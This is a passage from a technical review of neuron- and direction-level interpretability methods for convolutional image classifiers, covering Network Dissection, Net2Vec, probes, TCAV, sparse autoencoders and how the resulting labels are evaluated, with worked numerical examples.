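\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.
$$

6. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

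The sums include only images with labels of the same category as $c$, because an image without material labels, for example, can't be used to test whether a unit detects wood.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the concept covers 600, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union contains 400 + 600 − 100 = 900 pixels, so the IoU is 100/900, or 0.11. This is nearly three times the cut-off, although three quarters of the active pixels lie outside the concept and the unit is inactive on five sixths of the concept's pixels.

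Summing before dividing gives more weight to images with large areas. If a second image has 50 active pixels and 50 concept pixels with no overlap, the combined score is 100/1,000, or 0.10, while the average of the two separate scores would be 0.06.

The threshold also caps the score. Each unit is active on only about 0.5% of the pixels, so if a concept covers 5% of them, even a unit that is active nowhere else can't score much above 0.1. A fairly good detector can therefore have a low IoU. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a variant with a top-1% threshold to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. One unit scored only 0.09 for "airplane", but a cut-off on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

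The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Other values change the number of detectors, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that they don't change the ranking of networks. Keeping only the best label is a more serious problem because it hides polysemantic units. A unit that responds to both cats and cars would be counted as a detector for only one of them. A unit whose concept is missing from Broden gets either no label or the nearest one available. Later methods combine several labels or have a language model write one.

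### How the counts vary with layer, architecture and task

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports how the kinds of unit change with depth in an AlexNet trained on scenes. People described each unit from the image patches that activate it most, and other raters confirmed or rejected the descriptions. The table counts the units with confirmed descriptions. Its last two rows show how often raters accepted the human descriptions and the Network Dissection labels for these units.

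| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
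| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In later layers, units respond less to colours and textures and more to objects, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had found. The automatic labels are worst in the early layers, where Broden often lacks a suitable word. For example, people described one conv4 unit as responding to horizontal lines, but its best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

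VGG-16 shows a similar progression within its last few layers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the 512 units of its final convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts (25).

To compare networks, Zhou and colleagues counted the different concepts that at least one unit in the last convolutional layer detects, which they call unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet (also very deep), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but width may also contribute to the ranking, since these layers differ in width and VGG came first when the count was divided by the number of units. In a version of AlexNet without the large fully connected layers, widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors with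 nearly the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

A network's detectors also depend on its training task. Networks trained on Places again had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as reassembling a scrambled image, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that had learned to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, since it had never received colour as input.

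A unit's label can also change when the network is retrained for a different task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their labels. A unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows.

### Rotating a layer's axes

All these counts rest on the assumption that it makes sense to label individual units. An earlier study had concluded that random combinations of units were as interpretable as individual units. If so, we would learn something about the layer as a whole from the labels, but nothing special about its units.

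Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position, the layer produces a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$. They multiplied it by a random rotation $Q$, a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. Each number in the new list $r=Qf(x)$ is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights of about 1/16 in size. The rotation loses no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, then

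$$
g'(r)=g(Q^{\top}r)
$$

first undoes the rotation and so produces exactly the same class scores. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer without a built-in step to undo the rotation. They fixed the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly, and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The similar results make sense because a fully connected layer can absorb a rotation into its weights.

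The conflict with the earlier study seems to arise because the two studies judged directions differently. The earlier one looked at the images that activate a direction most, which can look coherent even for a random direction. For example, the top images for one of Zhou and colleagues' rotated directions consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

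Individual units are therefore a much better basis than a random one, at least for the concepts in Broden. The experiment doesn't show that they are the best basis, because it didn't compare them with directions chosen to fit a concept. It also doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning. Since classification works equally well after rotation, accuracy can't be used to infer how interpretable the units are. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets training rotate the axes more easily.

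### Splitting the variance of a whole layer

Properties often occur together in labelled photographs, but computer graphics let researchers change one while keeping the others fixed. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds while varying properties such as viewpoint, colour and style (the particular 3D model). They measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations came from each property.

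Let $F(\theta)$ be the layer's activations for an image with settings $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)$, minus their average over all the images. The contribution of factor $k$ at setting $t$ is the average over all images with that setting:

$$
F_k(t)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\theta)\mid\theta_k=t\,].
$$

What these contributions leave unexplained is the residual $\Delta$:

$$
F(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}F_k(\theta_k)+\Delta(\theta).
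$$

Because the images cover every combination of settings, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$
\operatorname{var}(F)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\operatorname{var}(F_k)+\operatorname{var}(\Delta).
$$

A single unit might have activations of 1 and 3 for rendered front and side views of one chair, and 5 and 11 for the same views of a second chair. The average is 5 and the variance is 14. The first chair averages 3 below the overall mean and the second 3 above, so style contributes a variance of 9. The front views average 2 below and the side views 2 above, so viewpoint contributes 4. The remaining 1 is the residual, which arises because turning the first chair from front to side raises the activation by only 2, while turning the second raises it by 6. Style therefore accounts for 64% of the variance, viewpoint for 29% and the interaction between them for 7%.

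Aubry and Russell applied this to AlexNet, to a network of the same design trained on Places, and to an early VGG network. The table shows how the shares change from pool5, after the last convolutional layer, to fc7, the second fully connected layer. "Viewpoint" averages separate experiments on rotation, position and size. The colour figures come from further experiments that varied colour and style.

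| Share of variance, pool5 → fc7 | AlexNet | Places network | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26% → 16% | 27% → 18% | 21% → 12% |
| Style (with viewpoint) | 28% → 49% | 27% → 49% | 26% → 56% |
| Residual (with viewpoint) | 45% → 35% | 47% → 33% | 52% → 32% |
| Object colour | 23% → 24% | 23% → 35% | 15% → 25% |
| Background colour | 17% → 14% | 24% → 35% | 9% → 14% |

In all three networks, the later layer varies less with viewpoint and more with the particular object. The residual also falls, which means the later layer's response is closer to a sum of the two effects. Background colour matters much more in the scene network, plausibly because it is a better clue to the kind of scene than to the kind of object.

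The pattern was similar but weaker for real photographs. In photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints, rotation's share in AlexNet fell only from 35% to 30%. In another test, Aubry and Russell matched photographs of chairs to the rendered chair with the most similar activations. With pool5 activations, the match had the right orientation to within 20 degrees for 60% of photographs, compared with only 26% with fc7 activations.

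The shares depend on the range of variation in the images. For example, rendering the chairs only in pale colours would reduce colour's share even though the network stayed the same. The shares also describe the layer as a whole, so they don't identify which units or directions represent viewpoint.

### Directions fitted to labels

#### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the combination of units that best represents each concept in Broden. To outline a concept, they start with the same top-0.5% thresholds as Network Dissection but learn a weight $w_k$ for each channel:

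$$
M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. A pixel belongs to the predicted outline if $M$ exceeds ½, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. To decide whether a concept is present anywhere in an image, they combine the channels' average activations instead:

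$$
f(x;w,b)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar A_k(x)\Big).
$$

Giving one channel a weight of 1 and all others 0 reproduces the single-unit outline. Other weights can combine units. For example, with a weight of 1 for a unit that responds to cats and cars, and −2 for a unit that responds only to cars, the sum is positive on cats and negative on cars. Positive weights on a unit for dog heads and a unit for dog legs can give a sum that responds to both.

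In AlexNet's conv5, the learned combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter at outlining 76% of concepts and at classifying 88%. In the earlier layers, both figures were between 82% and 92%. The exceptions were mostly concepts with very few training examples or very small objects. Outlining performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, most kinds of concept needed about 50 filters.

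Many filters also corresponded to several concepts. About 15% of conv1 filters were each the best single filter for outlining at least 20 concepts, although some sharing is unavoidable because there were more than ten concepts per filter. One conv5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may represent a sensible general concept that has no label, such as the torso of a farm animal.

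These findings are compatible with the rotation experiment, because units can match concepts far better than random directions do but less well than directions fitted to those concepts. In conv5, for 82% of the concepts, filters with higher single-unit scores tended to get larger positive weights.

Fong and Vedaldi also criticise judging a filter by its strongest responses. In many images that contain a concept, the best single filter for that concept did not overlap with it, often because the filter's response never exceeded the threshold. The learned combinations of filters for "dog" and "airplane" gave useful outlines even on images near the bottom of the range.

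Each concept has a list of weights, so one can compare concepts by the angle between their lists. With the outlining weights, the nearest concepts to "dog" are "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). With the classification weights, they are "muzzle" and "paw". Outlining a dog requires features that distinguish its pixels from the background, and other animals have similar pixels. To detect that a dog is somewhere in the image, recognising any part of it is enough. The same concept in the same layer can therefore have different directions depending on the task used to find them.

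#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations of one layer as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate probe for each layer to predict the image's class:

$$
\hat y=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b),
$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $W$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training changes. Each row of $W$ is a direction for one class. The same method works for any other labelled property.

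In ResNet-50, the probes' error on the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at almost every block, although training had optimised only the final output. The later probes also had the advantage of more inputs, because Alain and Bengio reduced each feature map to one number and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048.

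This improvement means that a linear classifier can use information about the class more easily in later layers. Those layers don't contain more of that information, because each layer computes its output from the previous one and so can't add information about the image.

A probe can succeed on an untrained network. On handwritten digits, probes on an untrained convolutional network reduced the error from 8% to 2%, because random filters followed by ReLUs make the digits easier to separate. An argument that training produced a representation therefore needs a comparison with the same probe on an untrained network.

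#### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked how a class score changes when the activations move in a concept's direction. To find the direction for "striped", for example, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, record a layer's activations on both, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The concept does not have to be one of the labels the network was trained on, and 30 photographs were enough in one case.

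If $f(x)$ is the list of activations on image $x$ and $h_k$ computes the logit of class $k$ from it, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

$$
S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C.
$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images $X_k$ of the class for which this is positive:

$$
\text{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.
$$

Suppose a layer has two units and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra logit for one photograph is (3, −1), the sensitivity is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a small step towards stripes raises the logit. With a gradient of (1, −2), the sensitivity would be −1. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8.

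The score doesn't depend on how large the sensitivities are, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image scores 1. If the layer feeds directly into the logits, the gradient is the same for every image, and the score is 1 or 0 unless the sensitivity is exactly zero.

Any set of photographs yields a direction, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which points to a bias in the training photographs.

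### Directions found without labels

Net2Vec, probes and concept activation vectors can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions using the activations alone. For a list of activations $x$, it computes a longer list of features $z$ and uses them to reconstruct $x$:

$$
z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad
\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_k z_k d_k.
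$$

The columns $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and $z_k$ measures how strongly each is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

$$
\mathcal L=\operatorname{MSE}(\hat x,x)+\lambda\operatorname{mean}(|z|).
$$

The penalty makes the features sparse. Suppose a layer has two units and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) can be written as 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, with coefficients totalling 1.4, or as 1 of the third. The penalty favours the third because the total is smaller. If this combination is common, giving it its own direction lowers the penalty often, so the autoencoder can find more features than the layer has units.

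But the objective rewards a common combination whether or not it is a single concept. If the first unit measures boats and the second measures water, and they nearly always appear together, the description that scores best on the objective is one feature for boats on water.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports features of this mixed kind. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature maps have 768 channels at 49 positions, so each photograph provides 49 lists of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder expanded each list to 8,192 features and reproduced 99.8% of the variance on test images.

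Sharma ranked the features by how strongly they responded to their top 50 image patches and inspected the first hundred. Several matched recognisable structures, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the windows of business jets. Others matched less clearly. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. Another combined landing-gear struts with parts of the fuselage, only on the Dash 8. Such features may help distinguish aircraft without corresponding to any part an engineer would name. Sharma describes some features as polysemantic and others as combinations of a part and its surroundings.

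*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also applies this method to Inception V1, using a version that keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input. It gives examples of related features concentrated in one of the parallel branches of a block, and of features that the network seems to spread over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer could miss.

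#### Whether the features are interpretable

Accurate reconstruction and sparse features don't guarantee that the directions mean anything to people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures of quality with a test of interpretability. A language model proposes a concept from captions of the patches that excite a feature, and a language model then predicts the feature's activation on other patches from that concept. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and a user study supported this measure. The standard measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how nearly perpendicular the directions are, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. The experiments used vision transformers, but the argument applies equally to convolutional networks because the autoencoder's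 objective is the same.

Most researchers interpret sparse features by looking at their top-activating images, so they face the old problem of properties that occur together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such properties by changing a feature and turning the altered activations back into an image. If $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $d_k$ its direction, they replace the original activations $h$ with

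$$
h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,d_k.
$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. A separate network then decodes $h'$ into an image, where one can look for the difference. For example, two features might respond to the same spotted feathers, but one changes whether there are spots and the other changes how dense they are.

To measure whether this helps, they gave an AI model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. On bird photographs and features of the vision model DINOv3, accuracy was 63% with a written description, 66% with top-activating images, and 73% with both top-activating images and images with low activations. Adding the reconstructions raised this to 75%. On ImageNet, which has broader categories, the reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly, from 77% to 76%. Images with low activations thus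 helped more than the reconstructions, and they take much less work to produce.

### Why a readable property need not be a used one

Like feature inversion, most of these methods can recover a property that the network never uses. A probe or a Net2Vec combination can rely on a unit that has no effect on any later layer, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct everything that varies in the layer, whether or not later layers use it.

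The TCAV score uses a gradient to try to close this gap. Kim and colleagues tested it on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check in another way. They wrote captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the training set, the caption always named the right class. In the others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. They trained a network on each version and then tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied on the picture, even the one trained with captions that were always right. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time.

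The match is encouraging, but the researchers could completely separate the two concepts in the experiment. In ordinary photographs, the direction for one concept can include part of another. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The concept activation vectors for the two were nearly the same, and moving a generative model's activations towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

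A concept the network ignores can look important if it often appears alongside one the network uses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simple way to compute a concept's direction, by subtracting the average activations on random photographs from those on photographs of the concept. Suppose one unit is 1 when there is a beard and another is 1 when there is a necktie, and each is 0 otherwise. Beards appear in 90% of the necktie photographs and 10% of the random ones, which contain no neckties. The direction for "necktie" is then (0.8, 1). If the class logit equals the beard unit, its gradient is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to "necktie" is positive for every image and the TCAV score is 1, even though the network ignores neckties. Repeating the test with new random photographs won't expose the error, because beards will be rare in those too.

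A linear classifier could avoid the mistake here by using only the necktie unit. In a real layer, where no unit measures neckties perfectly, the beard unit would improve the classifier's guesses, so it would receive some weight. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that the usual methods fit each direction separately, and it pushes the directions apart afterwards. *ICON decomposition* argues that this treats only a symptom, and that one has to analyse the correlated concepts and the outcome together to find what each concept contributes.

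Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, instead build use into the search for directions. For each image they take the activations $a$ and a second list $c$, which describes how the class score responds to changes in each unit. A set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, has relevance

$$
R=(U^{\top}a)^{\top}(U^{\top}c),
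$$

and they choose $U$ to make the average relevance as high as possible. Suppose one unit varies between −10 and 10 but has no effect on the score, and another varies between −1 and 1 and determines it. A method that looks for variance picks the first unit. For an image on which both are at their maximum, $a=(10,1)$ and $c=(0,1)$, so the first has a relevance of 0 and the second a relevance of 1. In VGG-16, a related method split the evidence for "basketball" into four parts: the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. The result is only as good as the method that supplies $c$.

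One can also change a feature and measure how the predictions change. *SALVE* does this with a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten ImageNet classes. One feature responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it by reducing the corresponding weights in the final layer lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, even though the feature responded to both. The network may still use the tower feature to recognise churches, but stained glass and other features may be enough when it is suppressed.

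## Whether a unit's label is right and whether the unit matters

As with the tower feature, a label can describe a unit's activity correctly and still reveal little about how the network uses it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Researchers can test whether a label predicts activity using only photographs, but they must change the network to test whether it uses the unit.

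### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked whether units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers should be called object detectors. They recorded activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and compared several measures of selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to others.

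Precision is the share of the images above a threshold that belong to the class. Recall is the share of the class's images that are above the threshold. When Zhou, Khosla and colleagues required more than 75% of a unit's top 60 images to fit one theme, they were setting a standard for precision alone. Unit 1199 of fc6 easily meets it, because 59 of its top 60 images show monarch butterflies. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so the unit misses 1,182 of them at this threshold, and 72 don't activate it at all. A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in other images:

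| Threshold | Monarchs above it (hits) | Other images above it (false alarms) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 98% | 5% |
| Lower (illustration) | 1,117 | 57,624 | 2% | 90% |

The top row gives the real counts for unit 1199. The other row shows a hypothetical case in which 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images exceed the threshold. Precision drops sharply because the other images outnumber the monarchs by 580 to one.

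Gale and colleagues chose the threshold for each unit that maximises

$$
\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1,
$$

where specificity is the share of the other images that stay below the threshold. The illustration has an informedness of 0.90 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.82, which is also the best value for unit 1199. At the unit's real best threshold, about 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. For every unit they examined, the figure was at least 96%.

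Another measure gave even more flattering results. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had compared a unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_A$, with its average on all other images, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{other}}}.
$$

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed scored above 0.9 on this index, but only 14 had a precision above 90%. The index is misleading for units that are usually inactive. Suppose a unit's activation averages 40 on monarchs, and is 0 on 96% of the other images and 40 on the remaining 4%. Its average on the other images is 1.6, so its selectivity is 0.92, yet almost 29,000 of those images activate it as strongly as a typical monarch does.

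Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but they acknowledge that this depends on what counts as a detector. Judging a unit by its share of false alarms is a harsh standard when the class is rare. The aeroplane unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues found in VGG-16 had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, so it carries a lot of information about aeroplanes. But only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are aeroplanes. If the unit has the same error rate on aeroplanes as on everything else, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs that activate it above its threshold show something else, so it could not be used alone to find aeroplanes.

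A unit can also respond to nearly all images that fit its label, yet respond almost as strongly to other images. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled 64 units of a scene classifier and searched the web for photographs of each label. They confirmed 32 of the labels, each because at least 80% of its photographs activated the unit. For the unit labelled "cars", the figure was 97.5%. On a separate set of photographs, however, this unit's average activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for photographs of the other labels.

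Gale and colleagues also tested synthetic images, using the sampling method of *Plug & Play Generative Networks* to make 100 per unit. They asked people whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6. When participants did agree on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6. Agreement was low partly because participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

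### Labels with more than one concept

Network Dissection keeps only one concept per unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searches for a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and scores it by the same intersection over union. Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, of which 150 lie on cats and 150 on cars. If each concept covers 300 pixels in total, "cat" scores 150/550, or 0.27, and so does "car". "Cat OR car" scores 300/700, or 0.43.

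There are too many formulas to try them all. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a benchmark for labels, explains that the method uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best formulas, adds one more concept to each, keeps the best results and repeats up to a fixed length. This can miss a good formula whose parts score badly on their own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the formula with the highest score.

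Even the best formula covers only the top of the unit's range, because pixels count as active only above a high threshold. To cover more of the range, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect, and that the images behind weaker activations are often very different from those behind the highest.

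Their own labels are weighted sums, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. If $c_t(x)$ measures whether concept $t$ is present in image $x$, the label predicts the activation

$$
\hat a(x)=\sum_t w_t\,c_t(x).
$$

This label predicts 3 for a photograph of a dog and 2 for one of a cat, while "dog OR cat" predicts the same value for both. The values $c_t$ come either from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. Anyone can test the label by correlating its predictions with the unit's actual activations on new images.

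Other methods don't need photographs annotated with concepts. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare a long list of words with the images that activate a unit, and chooses the best-matching word. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to caption the images that activate the unit most and a language model to summarise the captions. MAIA uses a language model to investigate the unit with tools for finding, generating and editing images.

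### Asking people about more than the top images

Researchers usually evaluate such labels by showing people the images that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits. This ignores weaker activations and photographs that fit the label without activating the unit, such as the 72 monarchs that leave unit 1199 at zero. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across the whole ImageNet validation set. Having three people check every image would have cost about $600 per label.

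A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare. If 50 out of 50,000 photographs show lizards, a random sample of 90 will usually contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues made informative images more likely to enter the sample. They chose image $i$ with probability

$$
q_i\;\propto\;\big|\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i+\epsilon\big|,
$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\tilde c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their average. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives the other images a chance too. To correct for the uneven sampling, each image then counts in inverse proportion to its probability, so an image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer ratings.

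The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept such as lizards, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false reports among 49,950 photographs without lizards. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of whether the concept was present. With two raters and 90 images, the cost fell to $0.72 per label.

They compared five methods on 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. One, INVERT, chooses the class name that best separates high from low activations. The table shows the average correlations when the prior was the same for every image.

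| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations ranked first overall and CLIP-Dissect second. Correlations were higher when SigLIP supplied the prior, but this could favour Linear Explanations, which had used SigLIP to find its labels. Its lead in the table doesn't depend on the SigLIP prior. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations. They suggest that the language-model methods produced labels that were too specific to the top images and varied more in quality.

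Even the winning labels predict little of a unit's activation. With a correlation of 0.178, the concept accounts for about 3% of the variance, although rating errors may lower the figure. The study allowed only one concept per label to keep the comparison fair and cheap. In an automated test on ResNet-50 that replaced the raters with SigLIP, Linear Explanations based on class labels scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of about four. Logical formulas built from Broden's concepts scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and single labels from Network Dissection scored 0.12, while the formulas that INVERT built from class names scored 0.23. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that Broden lacks the right concepts for this layer, such as animal species.

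### Language models that revise their guesses

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model test its guesses and improve them:

1. Start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five of which activate the unit strongly and five of which are random.
2. Ask the language model to propose a new concept after looking at the scoreboard.
3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of the concept.
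4. Run the pictures through the network, and add the concept to the scoreboard with the unit's average activation as its score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask for a more general concept that covers the top three, and score that too.

The starting list gave "pool table" as a possible label for one unit, but in the loop, "weightlifting" activated the unit more. The final step can then produce a broader label, such as "physical exercise".

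CoSy tests a unit's label by generating images from it and checking whether they activate the unit more than control photographs do. LINE did better on this benchmark than CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, an image generated from LINE's label activated the unit more than a control photograph in 97% of comparisons, against 85% to 88% for the other methods. But LINE has an advantage on CoSy, because it chooses labels by how strongly generated images activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also correlated the units' activations on real photographs with SigLIP's ratings of how well the label fits each photograph. All the correlations were below 0.1, and Describe-and-Dissect beat LINE on both networks trained on Places365.

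Another approach uses images with low activations to separate concepts that occur together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that responds to cartons but might get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. The method pairs each top image with a similar photograph that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton. A vision-language model receives both sets and proposes labels for what only the activating images contain.

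To choose among the labels, they represent each image as a list of numbers from CLIP, scaled to length 1. If $u$ is the list for a top image and $v$ the list for its partner, they subtract part of what the two have in common:

$$
u'=u-\gamma\,(u\cdot v)\,v.
$$

Suppose a vector's first number measures the match to "carton" and its second the match to "cat". A cat in a carton might be $u=(0.6,0.8)$, which matches "cat" better. If its partner is $v=(0,1)$, the result is $(0.6,0)$ with $\gamma=1$ and $(0.6,0.4)$ with $\gamma=0.5$, so "carton" becomes the better match in both cases.

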